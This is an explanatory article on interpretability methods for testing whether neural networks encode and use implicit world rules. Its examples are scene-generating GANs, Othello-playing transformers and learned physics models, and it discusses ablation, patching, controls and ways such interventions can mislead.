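# What interventions reveal about a model's implicit world rules

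## Background: states, rules and internal features

A neural network trained on photographs of churches can draw new churches, and it puts doors on buildings but not in the sky or on trees, although nobody gave it a rule about where doors belong. Perhaps the early stages of the computation never produce an internal signal for a door in the sky, or perhaps later stages would suppress such a signal if it arose. The pictures would look the same either way, but a researcher can tell the two apart by switching the door signal on at a spot in the sky while the network runs. If a door appears, the network had been drawing none there only because the signal never arose. If no door appears, a later stage blocks it. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports this experiment and found that later stages blocked the door.

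A deliberate change of this kind is called an intervention, or edit. The researcher changes numbers inside the network as it runs, but leaves the input and the trained weights alone. Forcing an internal signal off is an ablation, and forcing it on is an insertion. When later stages of the network suppress what the researcher inserted, this is called a veto. Researchers have used interventions to study what networks learn about world rules, meaning constraints on which situations, combinations or next steps are possible. These networks draw scenes, play board games, navigate streets or write text. How a network comes to obey a rule matters most on unfamiliar inputs, because good behavior on familiar inputs is a poor guide to how the network will behave on them.

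### Generators, transformers and features

A neural network is a calculation divided into layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on new numbers. These new numbers are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into an image. The church network is one half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training a second network learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator's weights shift so as to make that harder. Bau and colleagues write the generator as a function G from a random vector z to an image x, and cut it at some layer:

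r = h(z), x = f(r)

Here r is the full output of the chosen layer, h is the part of the network that computes r, and f is the part that turns r into a picture. In these generators r is a stack of small grids, one for each channel, or unit. Each grid holds a value for every location in the scene, so a researcher can switch a unit on in one place only. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit is strongly active roughly where the picture will show a table, whatever the table's color, material or angle.

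A transformer, the design behind current chatbots, works on a sequence of tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, and moves in a game-playing model. Its output is a score for every possible next token. For each position in the sequence the network maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, usually earlier ones, and its MLP part (a small network applied at each position separately) transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, give the update as

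h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention addition alone. They omit a rescaling step for simplicity. At any depth, then, the stream equals the initial encoding of the token plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. A researcher can add a vector to that sum just as a layer does. Later layers can also cancel the addition, or bring the old information back from positions that the researcher left untouched.

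A feature is a unit, a group of units or a direction in activation space that represents something, such as a door or an occupied square. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units, and the feature is present to the extent that the activations match the pattern. Researchers turned from single units to directions partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and can interfere. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and which has a causal effect on the behavior associated with that concept.

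Researchers often look for features by training a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so its success suggests that the property corresponds to a direction in activation space.

The training distribution is the range of inputs a network was trained on and how often each kind occurred. Inputs unlike these are out of distribution. Activations can also be out of distribution, because an intervention can produce activations that no ordinary input would.

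### State, rule and preference in one Othello position

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Play starts with four discs in the center, White on d4 and e5 and Black on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by outflanking opposing discs and flipping them. To outflank, the player puts a disc on an empty square so that a horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's color. Players must move if they can outflank at least one disc, and they forfeit the turn if they cannot. The game ends when neither side can move, and the side with more discs wins.

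Suppose Black opens on f5 in Othello. The white disc on e5 lies between black discs on d5 and f5, so it turns black. Black then holds d5, e4, e5 and f5, and White holds only d4. The state is this arrangement of discs plus the fact that it is White's turn. In this state, the rules allow White exactly three moves: f4, d6 and f6. Each traps one black disc between the new white disc and d4. A player's tendency to pick one of the three over the others is a preference. If strong players avoid f4, a network trained on their games will give f4 a low score, which can look much like the low score of an illegal square to someone who sees only the network's outputs.

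Illegal moves also differ in what it takes to recognize them. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) sorts them by the requirement they break: the square must be empty, the disc must outflank something, and the player must move in turn. In the position above, White cannot play d5 because it is occupied, or h8 because a disc there would outflank nothing. Black could outflank the white disc on d4 by playing c4, but White would outflank nothing there, so c4 is illegal only because it is White's turn. A network could correctly reject every occupied square and still treat c4 as legal.

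In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) separate state from rule formally by defining a game as a triplet (B₀, V, U): a starting board B₀, a validation rule V that maps a board to its set of legal moves, and an update rule U that maps a move and a board to the next board. A preference can then be written as a probability distribution over the moves in V(B). One of their variants keeps B₀ and V but changes U so that only the outermost two of the flanked discs flip. In a flanked row of three, the middle disc stays as it is, whereas ordinary Othello flips all three. The same list of moves therefore leads to different boards, and then to different legal moves. A network cannot work out the right board from a list of moves unless something inside it has the same effect as U, at least for the kinds of games it has seen. Getting the board right does not show how the network arrives at legal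 moves, which is the gap that Cao and colleagues set out to address. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a related distinction for language models, between tracking the facts of a situation and having found a compact principle that connects many facts.

The choice of training data affects how clearly a game's rules can be distinguished from players' preferences among legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version on championship games, in which experts were trying to win, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy. On games held back from training, the top-scored move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship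 version, 0.01% for the synthetic version and 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship collection held only about 140,000 games, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of expert preferences from that of the amount of data.

The same experimenters also removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a model on the rest. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, which memorized games cannot explain. The test departs only mildly from the training distribution, though, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

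### What counts as a world model

People use "world model" for several things, including separate modules that simulate the results of actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a narrower definition that experiments can test. It covers how a network represents states, but not the effects of actions. Roughly, a network uses a world model if some intermediate stage of its computation reflects the world in a simple way and the network's output depends on that reflection.

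| Symbol | Meaning | In the Othello case |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game being played |
| α | the observation that turns the world into data | writing down the moves |
| X | the input data | the list of moves |
| Z | the activations at an intermediate stage | the residual stream after some layer |
| M | the simplified picture of the world | the color or emptiness of each square |
| Y | the output | scores for the next move |

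The network computes a function f from X to Y. Cutting it at an intermediate stage gives f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ leads from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y. (The sign ∘ means "applied after".) Z contains a world model M if there are simple functions g, from Z to M, and φ₁, from W to M, such that

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Two routes lead from the world to the simplified picture, and they give the same result. One describes the game directly. The other writes down the moves, runs the first part of the network on them and uses g, in effect a probe, to read the board off the activations. The definition requires g to be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the board itself, which would make the definition empty.

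Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. In Othello, whether a square is occupied depends only on whether someone has played there, which is a linear function of the list of moves, so a linear probe that detects occupancy is not evidence of a learned world model. The color of a disc depends on all the flips since it was placed, and in general no linear function of the moves gives it. A world model is "emergent" only if it cannot be read just as simply from the output. This condition excludes, for example, a representation of sentiment in a network trained to classify sentiment.

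So far nothing connects M to the second part of the network. For that, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a causal world model. Choose some aspect A of the output and a function h that extracts it from Y. The model is causal if there is a function φ₂ from M to A such that

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

Anyone who knows M can then predict that aspect of the output and how it will change when someone edits M. In Othello, A might be the set of moves the network scores as legal, and φ₂ would be the validation rule V. If M determines the entire output, the model is "causally complete", which they expect only in small synthetic tasks. Their example of the weaker case is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero produced negative text and fixing it at one produced positive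 text, but the neuron alone could not determine the next character.

Under this definition, a system can perform perfectly without having a world model. A lookup table, for example, can play tic-tac-toe flawlessly without representing anything. Real networks rarely satisfy the definition's equations exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the equations as approximations and leave the required accuracy to context. They allow that a network may combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they regard Othello-GPT as such a mixture. In their terms, a network that approximately meets the conditions has a world model that explains part of its behavior. They also allow for "local" world models, which hold only for a subset of situations, and speculate that general-purpose systems will have only local ones.

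### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that an outside observer can decode information from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. An image generator computes the picture x from a layer's output r, as x = f(r), so r must contain everything needed to draw the picture, including whether it has a door. Bau and colleagues therefore take the presence of the information for granted and ask how the layer encodes it and which units cause the object to appear.

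Barez and colleagues give several reasons why a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the output. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. A powerful enough probe may also compute the property itself, or fit noise. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

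Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode from a small network's activations and what affects the network's output. They trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, to count black shapes. They then copied single tokens' activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing shapes, yet copying those patches' activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image left the answer at one. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the activations for a shape that both images contained changed the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang suggest that by the final layers the network has already moved the count to a separate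 summary token, though they call this account preliminary. The study used only artificial images, and the copying experiments covered 20 image pairs, so it doesn't establish how common such mismatches are.

Philosophers of mind have drawn a similar distinction. On one family of theories, an internal structure represents something outside when relations among its parts mirror relations among the outside things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such correspondences are easy to find, and argues that a system must also exploit them. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he sets two conditions for exploitation. The first is that processing must be causally sensitive to the internal structure. If the hues of a person's neurons happened to mirror something in the surroundings, they would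 still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to those hues. The second is that the correspondence must help explain success at a task. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids in a far galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are the standard example of a correspondence that meets both conditions. Their pattern of joint activity mirrors which places lie near each other, and on several models of route planning the rat relies on this match to find short paths. An intervention most directly tests causal sensitivity. Testing the second condition in Othello-GPT would require showing that a more accurate internal board leads to more legal moves.

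The distinction between what a probe can decode and what the network uses applies to rules as well as states. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations can tell legal moves from illegal ones and can distinguish the three kinds of violation. They leave to future work whether the network uses the directions these probes find when it scores its next move. Testing this would require pushing the activations toward a violation and recording what the network then plays.

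## How a feature is forced on or off, and how the result can mislead

A researcher who wants to push a network's activations toward a rule violation, or any other state, has to decide which activations to change and by how much. The researcher first chooses a variable, such as the color of the disc on e4 in Othello, and works out how the output should change when that variable changes.

### Making an edit

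The researcher next has to find the units or the direction that encode the variable. Bau and colleagues ranked the units of their generators by average causal effect, which for doors is how much the door area in the picture changes, on average, when units are turned on or off. Directions often come from the weights of a linear probe, or from a difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs with the feature minus the average over inputs without it. An optimizer can also search for the direction that best produces a desired output. A nonlinear probe gives no single direction to add, so the first Othello experimenters used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe's output matched the board they wanted.

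A direction that reads a feature accurately can alter other features when it is added to the activations. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (d + w, w), where d is the strength of a door signal and w is the brightness of the wall. A probe can recover d by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But increasing d alone changes only the first unit, so the right direction for the edit is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) raises d by two and lowers w by one, which darkens the wall as well. Subtracting the mean activations without a door from those with a door gives the right direction, provided that doors are equally common on bright and dark walls.

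The researcher also chooses a layer, a position and a strength. The layer should come after the network has computed the variable and before later layers have finished using it. The position is a place in the picture for an image generator and a token for a transformer. The edit may do nothing if it is too weak, or produce nonsense if it is too strong.

In the formulas below, h is the vector of activations at the chosen place and v is a direction of length one. The dot product v·h gives the feature's strength. The example uses h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the strength before any edit is 2.6.

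| Edit | Formula | New activations | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the first unit | h₁ ← 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Remove the direction | h − (v·h)v | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| Clamp the strength to c = 5 | h + (c − v·h)v | (4.44, 2.92) | 5 |
| Add the direction with strength β = 2 | h + βv | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 |
| Patch from a source with activations s = (1, 3) | h + (v·s − v·h)v | (3.24, 1.32) | 3 |

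Zeroing one unit leaves part of the feature in place because the feature's direction runs across both units. Removing the direction eliminates the feature but makes the second unit negative, which may never happen in ordinary use. Clamping sets the feature to the same strength on every input, whereas adding the direction shifts its existing strength. Patching replaces the feature's strength with its value from a run on another input and leaves the rest of h unchanged. A researcher can also patch all of a layer's activations at once.

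### Reading the outcome

After the edit, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher compares the output with what the rule requires in the edited state. In Othello, for example, after Black opens with f5, White may play f4, d6 or f6. If an edit changes the model's representation of the disc on e4 from black to white, f4 should become illegal, d6 and f6 should stay legal, and c6, e6 and g6 should become legal.

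If the network's scores change to match the edited state, this suggests that the network uses that state to choose moves. Several changes across the board are better evidence than one, because a direction that merely raised the score of e6 would not also make the network treat f4 as illegal.

When a model's implicit rule blocks an inserted feature, the edit at first seems to have failed. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by repeating the insertion where the rule permits the feature. If a door signal produces a door on a wall but nothing in the sky, the signal works and something about the sky suppresses it.

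If an edit changes nothing anywhere, the network may not use the direction, the edit may have been too weak, another copy of the information may have determined the output, or later layers may have compensated. If the output breaks down, with high scores for occupied squares or a picture that turns into noise, the edit has probably pushed the activations outside the range that later layers can process. The result then reveals little about any rule.

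### Controls, and two recent standards

A run without an edit provides the baseline. An equally large edit in a random direction indicates how much any disturbance of that size would change the output. An edit aimed at the wrong target, such as a different disc, should not produce the intended result. The researcher also has to check variables that should have stayed the same, because if an edit turns e4 white but accidentally empties d5, emptying d5 can itself change the legal moves.

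Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, in *Beliefs in Feedback* (November 2026), applied such comparisons to small transformers trained on sequences from two automata that react to each other's symbols. An observer can't see the automata's internal states but can keep a probability distribution over each automaton's states, which the experimenters call a belief. They knew how the automata worked, so they could calculate exactly what the network should predict for any pair of beliefs.

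In belief patching, the experimenters replace the belief about one automaton with a belief taken from another sequence:

h ← h + E(b′ − b)

Here b is the original belief, b′ is the replacement, and E is a matrix that translates beliefs into activations. They then compare the output with the exact prediction for the new pair of beliefs:

closed gap = 1 − KL(edited ‖ target) / KL(unedited ‖ target)

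The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of 1 means the edit reached the target, 0 means it brought no improvement, and a negative score means it made the prediction worse. The target keeps the belief about the other automaton fixed, so damage to that belief lowers the score.

In the main setup, patching closed about 98% of the gap. Edits of intermediate strength produced intermediate predictions, close to the exact calculation for the blended belief, so the edit did not just switch between two memorized answers. Patching did much worse when one automaton came from a different family. In the worst case the score was −41%, partly because the edit overwrote some of the network's encoding of the other belief. Removing the overlap between the edit and that encoding raised the score only to 14%, and Ehrlich and colleagues have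 no explanation for the remaining failure.

They also report that fitting E directly from beliefs to activations was crucial. Directions from probes sometimes tracked the belief but had little effect on the output, like the reading direction in the wall example. The experiment is limited because the edit came after the last layer, with only a rescaling and the final output step to follow, so no later layer could cancel it or compensate for it.

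Even if an edit changes the next output, the network may not continue from the edited state. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, August 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a single edit must start the intended trajectory and the network must then continue it without new observations or further edits. The network predicts the motion of two colliding objects and carries a vector of 192 numbers from one time step to the next. The edit changes one object's velocity, and the network then runs for 12 steps. A simulator supplies the correct trajectory.

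To build the edit, Liu and Chen collected 1,024 differences between internal states with and without a velocity change, and extracted the main directions among them. A fitted formula uses the physical state and the requested change to calculate how far to push along each direction. They tried several numbers of directions, and four was the smallest that passed. They then repeated the procedure unchanged on three newly trained networks. It met all the criteria in two and fell short in the third, where only 71% of edits succeeded in scenes without collisions. Random pushes of equal size did not meet the target in any of the three networks, and edits for the wrong object or the wrong time also failed to reproduce the effect.

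The controls mattered most when Liu and Chen tried to change an object's position. The intended edit met the basic accuracy target in all three networks they tested, but so did random edits and no edit at all. The velocity result is also limited, because the training data included sudden velocity changes, so the network had practice with the kind of event the edit imitates. Within one step, almost all of the velocity edit's effect had spread beyond the four directions, so editing those directions can change the state, but they don't contain all of it.

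### Activations that never occur naturally

An edited vector can be one that the network never produces, even when each number in it comes from a real input. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough patches of this kind will produce a vector outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. It also reports that three common editing methods each moved activations in trained networks away from their natural distribution.

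Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, and the unnatural part u satisfies Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh and the layer's output stays the same. Other departures can produce the expected result by a route that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that assigns inputs to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes

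max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Of the three units that take these activations as input, the third is zero for all four. The class A mean minus the class B mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose negative last coordinate never occurs naturally. The third unit rises to 0.5 while the other two stay at zero, so the network answers A through a unit that is inactive in its ordinary A answers.

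Moving the edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural A activations makes the effect disappear. That mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two A activations, but the network does not classify it as A. The average activation over inputs with a feature can therefore fail to represent the feature, which is a general weakness of difference-of-means edits.

An unnatural edit can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the toy network. The same edit gave the intended answer when the signal was low, but as the signal increased, the edit triggered a third class at a lower signal value than any natural activation would have.

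Their main remedy is to choose edits partly by how close they stay to natural activations with the same variable values. In a synthetic test, this cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits produced the intended answer as often as before, more than 99% of the time. Alignments found this way also transferred better to classes left out of the fitting. Grant and colleagues caution that even a small departure can activate a hidden route, and they advise researchers to report how far their edits depart from natural activations and to test the edits in several contexts.

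Studies of world rules cannot confine every edit to natural activations, because they may need to test combinations that the generator never produces, such as a strong door signal in the sky. If the door fails to appear, later layers may have learned a constraint on doors, or they may discard unfamiliar activations in general. Adding random patterns of equal strength in the same spot would help to distinguish these explanations. If the random patterns visibly change the image and the door signal does not, the layers are probably not just discarding anything unfamiliar.

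### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

An optimizer that searches for an effective direction can find one that the network does not ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three internal units. For an input x, the activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network therefore returns x, which only the third unit carries to the output. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

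Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the third unit had been patched. The edit takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and uses it to activate the dormant unit. It controls the output perfectly but suggests a false explanation of how the network normally computes it.

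Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced how the model keeps track of the order of the names and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the preference. At least three quarters of the MLP's 3,072 internal dimensions cannot affect its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in such dimensions, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

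A direction in the residual stream, at a point where earlier work had located the signal, behaved differently. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output still left a reduction of 127.5%. This contrast is the reason for the recommended safeguards, which are to remove that part of any direction being tested, check that the effect survives, and compare it with the effect of patching the whole component.

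Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that good directions also fail the test of removing the ineffective part. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this part alone gives an output of 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. The output is lower because they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula uses vectors of length one, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But rescaling also restores the output for the misleading direction, so this small network cannot show that the test separates good directions from bad ones.

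Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one can matter without reversing the answer alone. The reply's worked example does not address the comparison with the whole MLP. If that layer normally carried the order of the names, replacing all of its activations should have pushed the answer in the same direction as replacing part of them.

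The deeper disagreement is over what makes a pathway real. Wu and colleagues regard these effects as discoveries about distributed representations and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates in the toy network, because rotating the three units makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. The dispute may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but it does matter for a claim that a network ordinarily follows a rule by using a particular feature.

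### Later layers that compensate

Ablations can hide a real cause. Suppose unit a normally has the value 1, a later unit b computes max(0, 1 − a), and the output is a + b. In ordinary use, b is 0 and the output comes entirely from a. When a researcher sets a to 0, b rises to 1 and the output does not change, so a appears irrelevant.

Researchers call this self-repair. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others that found it in large language models, where normally inactive backup components became active after an ablation. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a feature. In the example, holding b at its ordinary value of zero while ablating a brings the output down to zero and reveals a's direct contribution. Ablating both units gives the same result. In a large network, the researcher has to find the backup components first, and holding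 many of them fixed can create an unnatural combination of activations.

Self-repair can also be mistaken for a veto, because later layers counteract the edit in both cases. But in self-repair, a backup component restores the lost information whether or not the edited state would have broken a rule. To attribute the result to a rule, the researcher needs matched edits, some that lead to permitted states and some that lead to forbidden ones. If no edit can move a navigation network's represented position to another street corner, even one it could easily have reached, a rule about possible routes does not explain the failure.

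### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

Some researchers start with a complete algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. In the task with Mary and John, the algorithm might have one internal variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. An alignment map φ re-expresses the network's activations so that the variable has its own coordinates. The researcher replaces those coordinates with values from another input, converts the result back to ordinary activations and runs the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of runs in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's after the same change. Training adjusts φ to maximize this accuracy while the network's weights stay fixed.

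*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between practically any algorithm and any network that performs the task. The theorem requires a countable set of inputs, layers that keep different inputs distinct, and at least one activation in each layer that leads to each possible output. It also requires enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs from the activations and send each edited vector to an activation that yields the required answer. The map itself then contains the algorithm, so a perfect score is not evidence that the network uses it.

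The experiments show that training can find such maps. With a flexible φ, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the names task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

These results suggest two checks: running the search on an untrained copy of the network and testing the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for fitting and testing, the flexible map did poorly, as expected if it had memorized particular activations. But maps still scored well on new sentences with familiar names, so the new cases need to differ in what the map could have memorized, such as the names.

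Restricting φ to simple functions helps for the same reason that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require a simple function between activations and world model. But a linear map will miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, and it is still unclear how serious this problem is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, but knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence for nonlinear encoding and conclude that the choice of map has to depend on the case.

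A linear map can also be wrong. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can join causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable in the hypothesis. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. More expressive linear maps made such false pathways more likely, while pure rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when the network and the algorithm respond identically to corresponding interventions, it can remain unclear which part of the network represents which variable.

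## Scene generators: where a door can and cannot be drawn

In the church experiment, the generator was trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, and only the discriminator received photographs as input. A door in the sky would make a picture easy for the discriminator to classify as fake, so training discourages such pictures, even though nobody labels the doors, walls or sky.

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, a design that Karras and colleagues published in 2018, with a separate generator for each type of scene. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that used the same design, gives its dimensions. The generator has 15 layers, starts from a grid of 4 by 4 locations and ends with a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. At layer 4, where the door edits take place, each location has 512 units. The grid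 at that layer is 8 by 8, so each location corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Later layers combine neighboring locations, so an edit can also change the picture outside its patch.

### Matching units to objects

To find out which units correspond to doors, the experimenters needed to know where the doors were in thousands of generated pictures. They used a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel of an image as door, tree, sky and so on. They enlarged each unit's grid to the size of the picture, marked the pixels where its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared this region with the pixels that the segmentation model assigned to an object. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

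IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Both counts are averages over many generated images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, a table covers 150, and 70 pixels are in both regions, the union has 180 pixels and the IoU is 70/180, or about 0.39. The unit that tracks tables in the dining-room generator scored 0.34. For two regions of equal size, that score means only about half of each overlaps the other, so even a good match is partial. The threshold for each unit and object is set to make the marked region as informative as possible about where the object is, relative to the combined uncertainty about both regions.

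In a living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, while units from layer 10 onward mostly matched materials, edges and colors. Layer 4 is a reasonable place to insert a door because the generator already represents objects there and still has most of its layers left to turn them into pixels.

The experimenters also checked the labels against human judgment. People looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the people chose the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those units, and for 149 of those 154, most raters accepted the label.

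Many units can match the same object. Layer 3 of the dining-room generator had 31 units for tables and parts of tables, and layer 4 of the living-room generator had 65 for sofas. To control an object, an experimenter therefore has to edit a group of units.

### Choosing twenty units that cause an object

A unit can match doors without helping to draw them. To measure its influence, Bau and colleagues compared two edited versions of each picture, one with a group of units forced off and one with the same group forced on:

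x_a = f(0, rest), x_i = f(k, rest)

As before, f is the part of the network that turns a layer's output into a picture, and "rest" stands for all the activations that the edit leaves alone. The constant k holds one value for each unit, which is its average activation at locations where the object is present. The average causal effect of the group on object c is

δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c marks the pixels that the segmentation model labels as c, and E averages over images and locations. The experimenters divide the result by how much of the picture the object normally covers, so that they can compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose doors normally cover 2% of the pixels, 5% after insertion and 1% after ablation. The difference is four percentage points, and dividing by 2% gives an effect of 2.

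There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. The experimenters instead gave each unit u a number α_u between 0 and 1 that sets how fully the edit applies to it. If r_u is the unit's original activation, then

partial ablation: (1 − α_u) r_u

partial insertion: α_u k_u + (1 − α_u) r_u

With r_u = 1, k_u = 5 and α_u = 0.5, ablation lowers the activation to 0.5 and insertion raises it to 3. Gradient descent then adjusts all 512 values of α to minimize

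−δ + λ‖α‖

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalizes large values of α, so a unit keeps a high value only if it contributes enough to the effect. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has a value of 1. After the search, the experimenters intervene on only the 20 units with the highest values.

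### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

Ablating 20 such units in a conference-room generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which group the experimenters switched off. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference-room tables and chairs. In some scenes the windows shrank, became fewer or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings.

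These effects depend on which 20 units are ablated. In a related experiment, Bau and colleagues picked out 20 units that produced visible flaws in the pictures. Ablating those units brought the pictures closer to real photographs, reducing a standard measure of distance from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left the distance almost unchanged, at 43.17.

The experimenters suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene must include it. In their view, chairs define a conference room, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. If they are right, an object's resistance to ablation would reveal a rule about what a scene must contain.

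A simpler explanation is that the generator uses more units for some objects than for others. Ablating 20 of the 65 units that match sofas in the living-room generator would leave 45, which might be enough to draw the sofas. A common object may well have more units, because the generator has to draw it often and in many forms. The follow-up found direct evidence of such redundancy in a kitchen generator. One unit's activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator also drew many large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units could evidently draw them too.

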